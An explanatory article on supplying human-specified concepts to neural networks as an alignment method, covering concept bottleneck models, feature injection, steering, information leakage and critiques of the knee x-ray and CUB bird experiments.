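# Supplying Human-Specified Concepts to a Learner's Representation as an Alignment Method

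## What it means to supply a concept to a learning system

Supplying a concept to a learning system means choosing a variable that people can name and check, and building it into what the system computes. The variable might be "bone spur present" in an x-ray or "distance to the ball" in a video game. Engineers do this to raise accuracy and make models easier to inspect. It is also one proposed method of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

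The method addresses a learning system's tendency to rely on the wrong variables. The system adjusts itself until its answers match those in a set of training examples, so any variable that goes along with the right one in those examples earns the same score. Researchers call these stand-ins shortcuts. According to *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models built in the usual way to detect COVID-19 in chest x-rays owed most of their performance to shortcuts. This was partly because researchers had taken images of infected patients from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another, so any trace of an image's origin also separated the two groups. Tests on images from elsewhere did not reliably expose the problem, because the same shortcuts can hold there too.

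In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) deliberately produced the fault. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, then changed which backgrounds went with which species for the test. A standard network misidentified most of the test birds.

A network may come to rely on a stand-in for the right variable even when it could have learned the variable itself. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small network trained to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Neither input is informative alone, so the network has to combine them. The data also contain a simpler feature that correlates directly with the answer. The paper proves that this simpler feature competes with the true one during training, and that it always comes to dominate when its correlation with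 the answer is as strong as possible. Large networks are far more complicated, but the result suggests that careless data collection is not the only cause of shortcuts.

### Representations and concepts

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, turns that list into another, and continues layer by layer until the last list gives the answer. The numbers in between are the network's *representation* of the input. In current language models, the representation at a single layer has several thousand numbers for each word or word fragment. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, which take whatever values helped reduce errors in training.

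A *concept* has a meaning that people fixed beforehand, and a *concept set* is the list of concepts they supply for a task. Koh and colleagues used ten concepts to grade knee x-rays, including bone spurs, calcification and a narrowed space between the bones. A network trained without this list may have no single number that corresponds to "bone spur present". The information may be spread over many numbers or absent.

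### The argument from alignment

People state what they want in terms of concepts. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses "Divide the juice fairly", a value about quantities, to show how a missing concept can prevent agreement on how to apply a shared value. Young children who watch the same amount of liquid poured into a tall, thin glass and a short, wide one believe the tall glass holds more. A child and an adult may both want a fair division and still disagree about which division is fair, because only the adult has the concept of volume.

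Suppose two situations differ in volume, but a system represents them identically. The system will act the same way in both, whatever rule it uses to get from the representation to an action. If fairness calls for different actions, the system will get at least one of them wrong. No instruction or reward can fix this while the representation stays the same.

Perhaps more often, a system has a variable that matches the concept only in familiar situations. Rane and colleagues cite an image classifier that had attached the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. A system built on that classifier and told to protect wolves would in practice protect snow.

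Mismatched concepts also mislead a machine when it tries to infer people's values by watching them. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), Rane and colleagues model this problem formally and describe a person standing in a bike lane without realising what it is. An observer that assumes the person knows it is a bike lane might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them.

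All this makes the concept necessary, but a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing may already represent volume, in which case supplying it again may add little. Having the concept is also not enough. Rane and colleagues accept in the 2024 paper that a resemblance between human and machine representations does not guarantee that the machine uses its concepts in a human-like way.

### Four ways to supply a concept

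The practice predates today's neural networks. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as age, eyeglasses and hair colour, then compared their scores to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) used 85 attributes to describe 50 kinds of animal, which let their system recognise animals it had no training pictures of.

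Methods differ in where the concept enters the computation. This placement determines whether the network's answer has to depend on the concept, and whether a person can change the concept's value and watch the answer change. The example for most of these methods will be a network that grades the severity of knee arthritis.

People can supply a concept as an auxiliary label. For example, they mark whether each training x-ray shows bone spurs, and training penalises the network for errors in predicting either the mark or the grade.

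> x-ray → representation → grade
> x-ray → representation → "bone spur present"

Both outputs draw on the same representation, so the hope is that it will encode information about bone spurs and that this will help with the grade. But nothing forces the grade to depend on that information. As Koh and colleagues point out, the grade stays the same if a doctor changes the bone-spur output from "yes" to "no". The extra labels may still be useful, since networks with auxiliary labels made slightly smaller errors in their tests than networks without them.

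*Bottleneck.* The network first predicts the named concepts and then computes the grade from those predictions alone.

> x-ray → "bone spur present", "joint space narrow", … → grade

Koh and colleagues write such a model as f(g(x)), where x is the x-ray, g computes the concept values and f turns them into a grade. f receives only these values, so the decision has to go through the concept layer. A doctor can also overwrite one value and let f recompute the grade, a step called concept correction here and "intervention" in most papers. The drawback is that someone has to label the concepts in the training data, though not in the x-rays the model later grades.

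Correcting a concept changes a value inside the model, without implying that the concept causes anything in the body. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany severe arthritis without causing it. Reducing the swelling would not change the arthritis, but correcting the model's value for swelling could still improve the model's grade for the arthritis.

In *feature injection*, a person, a sensor or a hand-written program works out the concept's value, and the network receives that value instead of being trained to predict it.

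> x-ray + "bone spur present" → representation → grade

A game-playing program could receive the distance to the ball in the same way. A person can change the injected value, but the answer may not change with it. The raw image can still influence the answer through a separate route, a *side channel*, and training may give the injected value almost no weight. Koh and colleagues note that a related problem arises in models that take predicted concepts as extra inputs, where nobody can change one concept in isolation because the same information may also arrive through the side channel. Withholding the raw image would close that route and make the design a bottleneck whose concepts come from outside.

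*Steering.* This works on a model that has already finished training, usually a language model.

> text → representation + concept direction → remaining layers → answer

Researchers compute a concept direction v from examples with and without the concept. It is a list of as many numbers as the model's representation h. While the model runs, they replace h with h + αv, where α sets how strongly to push toward the concept, and a negative α pushes away from it. This gives them direct control, since they can choose α and compare the answers, but the later layers may respond weakly or in an unwanted way.

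Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested 50 concepts on models from four families and found that steering works well only when three conditions are met. The model's remaining layers must be sensitive to movement along the steering direction, words that express the concept must already be somewhat likely, and the direction must point toward the concept in that context. Low sensitivity reduced the effect of steering by 84 percent, and low likelihood reduced it by 95 percent. A poorly matched direction could suppress the concept it was supposed to promote. The same direction can therefore work in one sentence and fail in the next, so a few successful demonstrations are weak evidence that steering gives dependable control.

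### Representing a concept, using it, and behaving better

Three claims about these methods need separate evidence, though discussions often conflate them. A system *represents* a concept if the concept's value can be recovered from its internal numbers. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes those numbers as input. A system *uses* the concept if changing the value inside the model changes the answer appropriately, which concept correction tests. It *behaves better* if the results people care about improve, for instance if it grades more x-rays correctly, including those from hospitals that supplied no training data.

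A model may represent a concept without using it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that a variable can be readable from a model's activations, its internal numbers, without having any causal effect on the output. Even when there is an effect, the best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. The direction that best detected a concept differed from the one that best steered it in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. A good detector accounts for variation among examples of the same kind. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference between the average example with the concept and the average without it.

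The distinction can matter a great deal in medical triage. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model's answers flagged 65 of the 144 hazardous cases, or 45 percent. A probe on its internal numbers was much better at telling hazardous cases from benign ones. Its AUROC was 98.2 percent, which means that, given one case of each kind, it would rank the hazardous one higher about 98 times in 100.

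Basu and colleagues subtract one figure from the other and report a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action. The subtraction is invalid because one figure is a ranking score and the other is the share of hazards flagged. The probe result also deserves some of the suspicion due to the x-ray models. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones came from real patient messages. A probe that could tell only which source a text came from would score about 83 percent, so some of the apparent knowledge of hazards may be knowledge of writing style.

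Still, attempts to use the internal information to improve answers mostly failed. The most successful intervention on Qwen pushed its representation along a direction that separated the hazards it had caught from those it had missed. With this change, the model caught 19 of the 79 hazards it had previously missed, but missed 4 of the 65 it had previously caught. These interventions gave people little control over the information, though the model may still use it.

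A model's behaviour can also improve without evidence that it uses the supplied concepts. In tests by Koh and colleagues, for example, auxiliary labels slightly reduced errors. A model that depends entirely on its concepts can perform worse as a result if people mislabelled them or left out one that the task requires.

### Complete concept sets and leakage

A concept set is *complete* for a task if, for anyone who knows the values of all its concepts, the input adds no further information about the answer. With X for the input, C for the concept values and Y for the answer, the condition is

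I(Y; X | C) = 0

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and the bar means C is already known.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, illustrates the condition with reptiles, which a model cannot classify reliably if "has scales" is missing from its list of concepts. Suppose the list contains only "four legs", "long tail" and "lays eggs". A lizard and a salamander can match on all three. If half the animals that fit this description are reptiles, someone who has only the list can do no better than guess, and lacks one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. A clear photograph would supply that bit by showing whether the animal has scales or smooth skin. For these animals, I(Y; X | C) is therefore one bit, and adding "has scales" to the list reduces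 it to zero.

In practice, the best one can hope for is a value close to zero. Espinosa Zarlenga regards incomplete sets as normal, since labels are expensive and it is hard to foresee every concept a task will need. Completeness also depends on the data. The shorter list might be complete for a collection of photographs with no salamanders or similar animals, but adding a salamander would make it incomplete. A complete list can also contain the wrong concepts. In the altered bird photographs of Koh and colleagues, each species had its own kind of background during training, so a list containing only "kind of background" would have satisfied the definition.

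When the list of concepts is incomplete, training can favor models that use information outside it. This information can reach the answer openly through a side channel that bypasses the concepts. It can also do so through *leakage*, which is hidden: the representation of a concept carries information beyond that concept's value, and the model uses the extra information to reach its answer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces leakage to concept sets that do not fully determine the answer. Earlier work had already proposed formal measures of leakage.

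Leakage is possible because many bottlenecks pass on a graded score instead of a yes or no. A model might score "long tail" at 0.97 for lizards and 0.91 for salamanders, and its second stage could learn to separate reptiles from amphibians by that difference. A person inspecting the concepts would see a long tail in both cases, but not how the model told the animals apart. If that person corrected both scores to 1, the difference would vanish, so an accurate correction could make the answer worse.

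Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having. When the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage cannot recover what the list leaves out. The extra information also need not interfere with correction if it is kept separate from the numbers that a person overwrites. One objection is that people can no longer reconstruct the model's reasoning from its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions. This reply understates the loss, because the answer of a bottleneck without leakage does follow from the concept values that people can inspect, even though it may be wrong more often.

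## Knee x-rays and birds: the first systematic test of concept bottlenecks

By 2020, concept bottlenecks had a reputation for reducing accuracy. Neural networks that went straight from image to answer had soon overtaken the attribute classifiers of Kumar, Lampert and their colleagues, so engineers seemed to have to choose between a model they could inspect and a more accurate one. A few groups had since built concepts into deep networks for particular jobs, such as diagnosing retinal disease. Koh and colleagues, at Stanford and Google, asked more generally whether a bottleneck reduces accuracy, whether people can improve a model's answers by correcting its concepts, and how much the training method matters.

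*Concept Bottleneck Models* starts with an ordinary network and resizes one of its layers to hold one number per concept. During training, the loss function penalises the network whenever one of these numbers differs from its concept's label. The resulting model is f(g(x)), where g is everything up to and including the resized layer and f is everything after it.

### Three training schemes

Each training example consists of an image x, its concept labels c and the correct answer y. L_C is the error in the predicted concepts, summed over all concepts, and L_Y is the error in the final answer. The sums below run over the training examples.

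The *independent* scheme trains the two halves separately. g learns to predict the concept labels, and f learns to compute the answer from the true labels:

g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c)

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y)

Once the model is in use, however, f receives g's predictions, which contain mistakes that f never met in training.

The *sequential* scheme trains g in the same way, then holds it fixed and trains f on g's predictions. This lets f adapt to the mistakes that g tends to make:

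f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

The *joint* scheme trains both halves at once:

f and g minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)]

The weight λ sets how much concept errors count. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes a standard network trained without the concept labels, and as λ grows very large, it behaves like a sequential bottleneck. At intermediate values, training can move the concept values away from their labels wherever this improves the answer.

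### The two datasets

The x-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The 36,369 data points came from 4,172 patients, and each showed one knee at one visit. The model had to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the standard measure of severity, which radiologists assign from visible features of the joint. Koh and colleagues merged the two lowest grades, which left a scale from 0 to 3.

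Radiologists had also scored 18 more specific features. Koh and colleagues dropped eight that at least 95 percent of the x-rays lacked, since the models had too few examples to learn them and graded less accurately when they were included. The remaining ten record bone spurs at four places in the knee, hardened bone at the same four places, and narrowing on each side of the joint. (The paper's main text also mentions calcification, but its appendix lists that among the dropped features.)

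The second dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, one crowdworker with no special knowledge of birds marked 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The labels were noisy, since one worker might choose "red belly" and another "rufous", a reddish brown, for the same species. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the photographs of crows had the label "black wings", all of them received it. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had.

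### Accuracy with and without the bottleneck

X-ray error in this table is the root mean square error, roughly the typical distance from the correct grade. Bird error is the share of photographs assigned to the wrong species.

| Model | X-ray error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, no concept labels | 0.441 | 0.175 |
| Auxiliary concept labels, no bottleneck | 0.425 | 0.162 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.199 |
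| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.240 |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the joint and sequential versions were slightly more accurate than the standard network. They also needed less data. A sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the examples did as well as the standard network trained on all of them.

Koh and colleagues call the bottlenecks comparable to standard networks on both tasks, but this overstates how well they did on birds. The independent bottleneck made over a third more errors than the standard network, and even the joint one made more. The lowest bird error, 0.162, came from the network that had concept labels but no bottleneck. Learning the attributes therefore helped with recognising birds, but forcing the decision through them made it less accurate. However, users can't change the most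 accurate network's decisions by correcting its concepts, because it has no bottleneck.

The experiments also gave a reason to supply concepts during training instead of looking for them afterwards. Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to the standard networks to recover the same concepts. For the birds, the probes got about 9 percent of attributes wrong, compared with 3 percent for the bottlenecks. For the x-rays, the average concept error was 0.68 with probes and 0.53 with bottlenecks.

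### Correcting the concepts

To test concept correction, Koh and colleagues simulated an expert with a program that replaced some of the predicted concept values with the recorded labels. For the x-rays, the program always corrected concepts in the same order, starting with the one whose correction had reduced error most on a separate set of patients. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, a far larger improvement than any change of training scheme had produced.

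The independent bottleneck was slightly less accurate than the other two before correction, but the most accurate once the program had replaced all ten predicted values with the true ones. Its second half, f, had been trained on true values. The other two schemes had trained f on predicted values, so the true ones were less like its training inputs.

One x-ray model, a joint bottleneck with λ = 0.01 that Koh and colleagues had trained as a control, got slightly worse when the program corrected its concept values. Training had penalized concept errors so lightly that the model's "bone spur" value did not match actual bone spurs well. f had learned to predict from that distorted value, so replacing it with the true one made its answers less accurate. The effect of a given λ depends on the size of the concept penalty relative to the penalty on the answer, which differs from task to task. The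 main joint model for birds also used λ = 0.01 and still predicted its attributes accurately.

Models with similar accuracy could differ in how much correction helped them. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer f in the x-ray models with a single linear layer, accuracy before correction stayed about the same, but corrections helped less, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

Correcting the bird model was more awkward because it took several groups of corrections to produce a large gain. The program changed related attributes together, on the assumption that a person who looks at a wing can report its colour without being asked about each possible colour. It picked the groups at random, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question. Later researchers found better orders.

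Correcting concepts was also technically difficult in the joint and sequential bird models, because f received raw scores with no upper or lower limit, so no particular number meant "yes". Koh and colleagues used a score near the top of the training range for "yes" and one near the bottom for "no". They also trained a joint model whose f received probabilities, which a person can set to 0 or 1. It responded better to correction, but its error without correction was 0.224, compared with 0.199 for the joint model that used raw scores.

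### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

Koh and colleagues used the altered bird photographs to test whether concepts can keep a model from relying on a shortcut. After they shuffled the backgrounds among the species, the standard network had an error of 0.627, compared with 0.482 for both the joint and independent bottlenecks and 0.496 for the sequential one.

Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to species sharing concepts. Suppose that each species appears against its own background in training, with robins always against the sky, and that 40 species have black wings. A standard network can recognise robins by associating them with the sky. A bottleneck would have to learn 40 different backgrounds to predict "black wings" from the background, so it is much simpler for it to use the wings themselves.

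This makes the shortcut harder to learn but does not remove it. Every bird of a species had the same attribute labels, so the background still determined all 112 labels in training. On the shuffled backgrounds, the bottlenecks got about 7 percent of attributes wrong, roughly twice their error on ordinary photographs, and misidentified nearly half the birds. A later design, in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), reduced the species error to 41.6 percent.

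*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) repeated the background test with several newer designs. With the full list of concepts and no corrections, a model that uses the same fixed representations of each concept for every image did better than two models that also pass on details of the particular image. The researchers suggest that sharing the representations blocks information unrelated to the concepts.

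Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary set of concepts does not necessarily make a model more robust. The benefit depends on which concepts people choose and on what changes between training and use. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) supports this with results on Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs water birds and land birds with water and land backgrounds. A bottleneck whose concepts included backgrounds relied on them. Retraining a linear version on bird concepts alone raised its accuracy on the worst-performing groups by about 13 percentage points. Retraining it on background concepts alone lowered that accuracy by 8 to 11 points but barely reduced accuracy on the groups that dominated training.

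### When concepts save data

Koh and colleagues also worked out mathematically when a bottleneck should beat a standard model, using a setting simple enough to solve. The input X has d numbers, the concepts C have k, and each step is linear with random noise:

C = XB + noise of variance σ_C²

Y = Cb + noise of variance σ_Y²

The standard model fits one linear regression from X to Y. The independent bottleneck fits one from X to C and another from C to Y. Noise makes some error unavoidable even for a perfect predictor, so the comparison is between the models' *excess error*, the mean squared error above that minimum. As the number of training examples n grows,

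excess error of bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

The bound comes from dividing the error that noise adds to the bottleneck by the error it adds to the standard model. The standard model estimates d coefficients from answers that contain both concept noise and answer noise, which adds about d(σ_Y² + σ_C²)/n to its error. In the bottleneck, the step from input to concepts adds about dσ_C²/n. Answer noise affects only the step from concepts to answers, which has k coefficients, and adds at most about kσ_Y²/n.

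Suppose there is one concept for every hundred inputs, so that k/d = 0.01, and the answers are much noisier than the concepts, with σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1. The bound is then (0.01 + 0.1)/(1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error. If the concepts are noisier instead, with σ_Y² = 0.1 and σ_C² = 1, the bound is 0.91 and the guaranteed advantage almost disappears. A short list of concepts helps most when people can label the concepts more reliably than the answer.

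A tenfold reduction in excess error may still be small in absolute terms. For the first set of noise levels, with 1,000 inputs of variance 1, ten concepts and 2,000 training examples, the formulas in the paper's appendix give a total mean squared error of about 2.20 for the standard model and 1.20 for the bottleneck. With 100,000 examples, the errors are about 1.11 and 1.10, because both models are close to the unavoidable error of 1.1. The reduction matters mainly when data are scarce, which fits the x-ray result.

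The setting favours the bottleneck in two ways. First, the input affects the answer only through the concepts, so the concept set is complete by construction. Second, each of the bottleneck's two regressions gets its own n examples, while the standard model gets n in total. Since deep networks are not linear regressions, the bound is also better evidence about what kind of concept list to look for than about how much a real model will gain.

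### A faultless corrector and shared labels

The correction experiments used a simulated expert, not human participants. The simulated expert always gave the recorded label, which for the birds was the majority vote for the species. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the bird results optimistic, since real experts make mistakes and birds of one species do not always look alike. They did leave out corrections for parts of the bird that a photograph did not show.

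The shared labels make the bird test easier than it looks. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) points out that each species has a unique list of attribute values. Filling in the whole list effectively tells the model the species. A person looking at a single photograph would often fill in the list differently, because of the bird's pose or because males and females of the species have different plumage.

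The x-ray experiment has a problem because, apart from joint-space narrowing, the Osteoarthritis Initiative scored the specific features only in patients who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed earlier researchers in entering zero for everyone else. As a result, the concepts mostly could not distinguish the two lowest grades, and Koh's team had to merge them. A bone-spur score above zero also means that the patient reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Copying that score into the model therefore gives it a hint about the grade as well as a better reading of the x-ray, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

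Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with a bottleneck might outperform either alone, because a single radiologist had supplied most of the concept values used as corrections, but they say that showing this would take more careful studies with people. A real radiologist would not always agree with the recorded labels. *ClinNet* (2026) describes Kellgren-Lawrence grading as inherently subjective and cites studies in which readers disagreed with one another and with their own earlier readings, especially in early disease.

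Later research largely kept the assumption that the person correcting the model makes no mistakes. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) states this assumption openly, and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still simulates corrections by copying in the true values. One exception, *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), collected bird labels that let people express how unsure they were. Uncertainty during correction strongly affected how well corrections worked, and training the model on uncertain labels did little to help it handle uncertain corrections.

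### The datasets as test beds

CUB, the bird dataset, became the standard test for concept bottlenecks. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB and six used the knee x-rays. They criticize the x-ray dataset for missing concept labels, and they could not check how noisy its labels were. They also say it is unclear which concepts best predict knee osteoarthritis from x-rays. Koh and colleagues had presented medicine as a promising field partly because doctors often define a diagnosis by standard concepts. The Kellgren-Lawrence grade is defined this way, but it may still leave out something that matters for the disease.

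The survey is more critical of the bird dataset. Skirzyński and colleagues list noisy, missing and subjective labels, and see no clear practical benefit in correcting a bird's attributes. Giving each species its majority-vote labels removed some of the noise but introduced other errors. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) observes that the vote improves overall performance but can make a model less fair. Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-level labels matched the original labels for each photograph only about 82 percent of the time. Keeping only the labels that workers were most certain of raised this to about 84 percent, so careless guesses explain little of the mismatch.

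Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers to identify the species from the original attribute labels alone. The best was right 37.5 percent of the time, whereas concept models commonly exceed 70 percent and the joint bottleneck of Koh and colleagues reached 80. A model that used only these attributes could still score above 37.5 percent, because the labels contain errors and a photograph can show degrees of an attribute that a yes-or-no label cannot record. But the gap is large enough to suggest that bird models get much of their accuracy from something other than the attributes as people see them, and later evidence indicates that predicted concepts can encode information beyond the attributes they are named for.

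With species-level labels, a network can identify the species from any cue and then output that species' list of attributes, which would earn a perfect concept score without examining a single attribute. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with 38,400 synthetic pictures of familiar species, each with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. People identified the new attribute 94 percent of the time. The independent bottleneck did so 41 percent of the time and the joint one 34 percent, although both had scored about 97 percent on the attributes in ordinary test photographs.

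Bader and colleagues recognise that those low scores could partly reflect a general bias against answering "yes". Such a bias would not as easily explain why both bottlenecks marked the replaced attribute as still present in nearly half the pictures. Bottlenecks trained on the labels for individual photographs made this mistake less often, but they were no better at detecting the new attribute.

To find the visual evidence behind each attribute, Saralajew and colleagues built a model that scores each attribute from one small patch of the photograph, and checked where that patch fell. After training on species-level labels, the patch was near the correct part of the bird for 80 percent of head attributes but only 18 percent of body attributes. The model often scored attributes of the body, wings and tail from a patch on the head, which is especially useful for telling species apart. When they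 trained it on labels for individual photographs instead, the figures were 59 percent for head attributes and 46 percent for body attributes.

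## When concept predictions carry hidden information about the answer

Two yes-or-no facts are enough to show exactly how leakage works.

Let A and B be independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the answer be "yes" if at least one of them is 1. The input reveals both flips, but people have supplied only A as a concept. If the bottleneck passes on only the value of A, the answer is certain when A is 1, but either answer is equally likely when A is 0. The best possible accuracy is therefore 75 percent.

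Most bottlenecks pass on a score between 0 and 1 instead. Suppose the scores for A are these:

| A | B | Answer | Score for A | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 0.9 | 1 |

The score rounds to the correct value of A every time. The model's second stage can also get every answer right by answering "yes" whenever the score is above 0.25, because the gap between 0.1 and 0.4 reveals B. If a person then replaces the scores with the true values of A, the scores in the first two rows both become 0. The second stage answers "no" for both rows, and accuracy falls back to 75 percent.

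Joint training can favour the leaky scores. The usual penalty for a yes-or-no prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct value. The scores in the table have an average concept penalty of about 0.21, and perfect scores would have none. But a model without information about B has an average answer penalty of at least 0.35, and the leak can remove almost all of that. The leaky scores therefore give a lower total penalty than perfect ones whenever λ, the weight on the concept penalty, is below about 1.7. Closer scores, such as 0.01 and 0.02, would have a lower concept penalty and reveal B just as well to a second stage sensitive enough to separate them.

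### Defining and measuring leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga sets out two kinds of leakage that earlier papers had distinguished. Let C_i be the true value of a concept, Ĉ_i its representation in the model, and Y the answer. *Task leakage* occurs when the representation carries more information about the answer than the true concept does:

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

*Inter-concept leakage* occurs when it carries more information about some other concept C_j than the true concept does:

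I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)

In the coin example, the answer has 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The true value of A removes 0.31 bits of it and the score for A removes all 0.81, so the task leakage is half a bit. If B were also on the concept list, there would be inter-concept leakage too, because the score for A carries half a bit of information about B, while the true value of A carries none.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a real model, whose representations may be long lists of continuous numbers. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate a closely related one:

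I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. Researchers train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's concept scores. If the second classifier assigns higher probabilities to the right answers on new examples than the first does, the scores must contain information about the answer that the true concepts don't.

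Makonnen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 30 levels of leakage and between 500 and 10,000 examples. The estimates followed the true level in nearly all settings, but how closely depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees that each reduce the errors of the ones before, was the most reliable. Random forests, which average many separate trees, often gave negative estimates, which are impossible for an amount of information. Larger datasets and less noise made the estimates steadier. The method therefore looks better suited to comparing models than to measuring how much any one of them leaks, and Makonnen and colleagues tested it only on artificial data. In a preliminary test with trained joint bottlenecks, estimated leakage fell as λ rose, as the coin example would suggest.

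*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. For the coins, this is 100 − 75 = 25 percentage points. The paper makes an exception for models with an open side channel, which can legitimately exceed that limit.

Both measures are zero by definition when the concept set is complete, so they cannot detect hidden information in such a model. Its scores can still carry information about one another, and correcting one can destroy information that the second stage was using.

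### One concept that did the work of ten

The first clear evidence of leakage came from the knee x-rays. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models whose bottleneck contained a single concept, such as one bone-spur score. They compared each model with a predictor that received the radiologist's value for the same concept. If the model's score contained only information about the concept, the model should have done no better than the predictor.

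| | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |

The joint models were far more accurate than the true concepts alone would allow. They were nearly as accurate with one concept as with ten, so the one predicted concept value must have contained a lot of information about the rest of the knee.

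Margeloiu and colleagues judged the other two kinds of bottleneck to be about as accurate as the true concept, and concluded that independent training might be the only scheme that works as intended. But the sequential models were slightly more accurate than the true concept in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the other. This could be mild leakage, or the model's graded scores could have smoothed out some noise in the radiologist's values.

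The same researchers also used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels to which a network's output is most sensitive, to see which parts of a bird photograph affected each concept score. In joint and independent models alike, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the legs. Margeloiu and colleagues warn that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks, so the maps are weaker evidence than the x-ray test. A score based on the wrong part of the bird is also a different fault from leakage. Such a score might contain no information beyond the concept's value and still be wrong for a bird with an unusual combination of features.

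### Leakage without any incentive

Training the concept predictor without the answer does not prevent leakage, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a collection of handwritten digits and trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct output was "no" for every image. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The concepts were useless for this, so accuracy should have been 50 percent, but it was 69 percent.

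The scores varied slightly, and this variation followed the main way the images differ from one another. That one dimension, taken directly from the images, predicts odd or even with 86 percent accuracy. The leak was a by-product of using graded scores, which depend on how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". This distance carries information about the input even when the verdict is always the same.

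Mahinpei and colleagues then replaced the concepts with meaningless ones. They drew random boundaries through the space of possible images and labelled each image by which side it fell on. With 100 such concepts, a model that used graded scores distinguished odd from even with 92 percent accuracy. A model that used yes-or-no values reached 78 percent, and the researchers conclude that yes-or-no concepts leak too. By the formal definitions, though, most of that 78 percent is not leakage, because the labels themselves contain the information. A hundred arbitrary facts about an image can together come close to identifying it. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the concepts in a bottleneck are relevant to the task.

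A missing concept made the problem worse. In another test, the answer was "yes" when at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concept labels for only two of them. The two known signs agree half the time, which settles the answer. Otherwise the third sign decides it, and a model without leakage can only guess. Its accuracy is therefore at most 75 percent (the paper's appendix puts the limit at about 83 percent, which is too high). Jointly trained bottlenecks exceeded 90 percent. The score for each known sign predicted the missing sign with an AUROC of about 0.75, where 0.5 would be chance.

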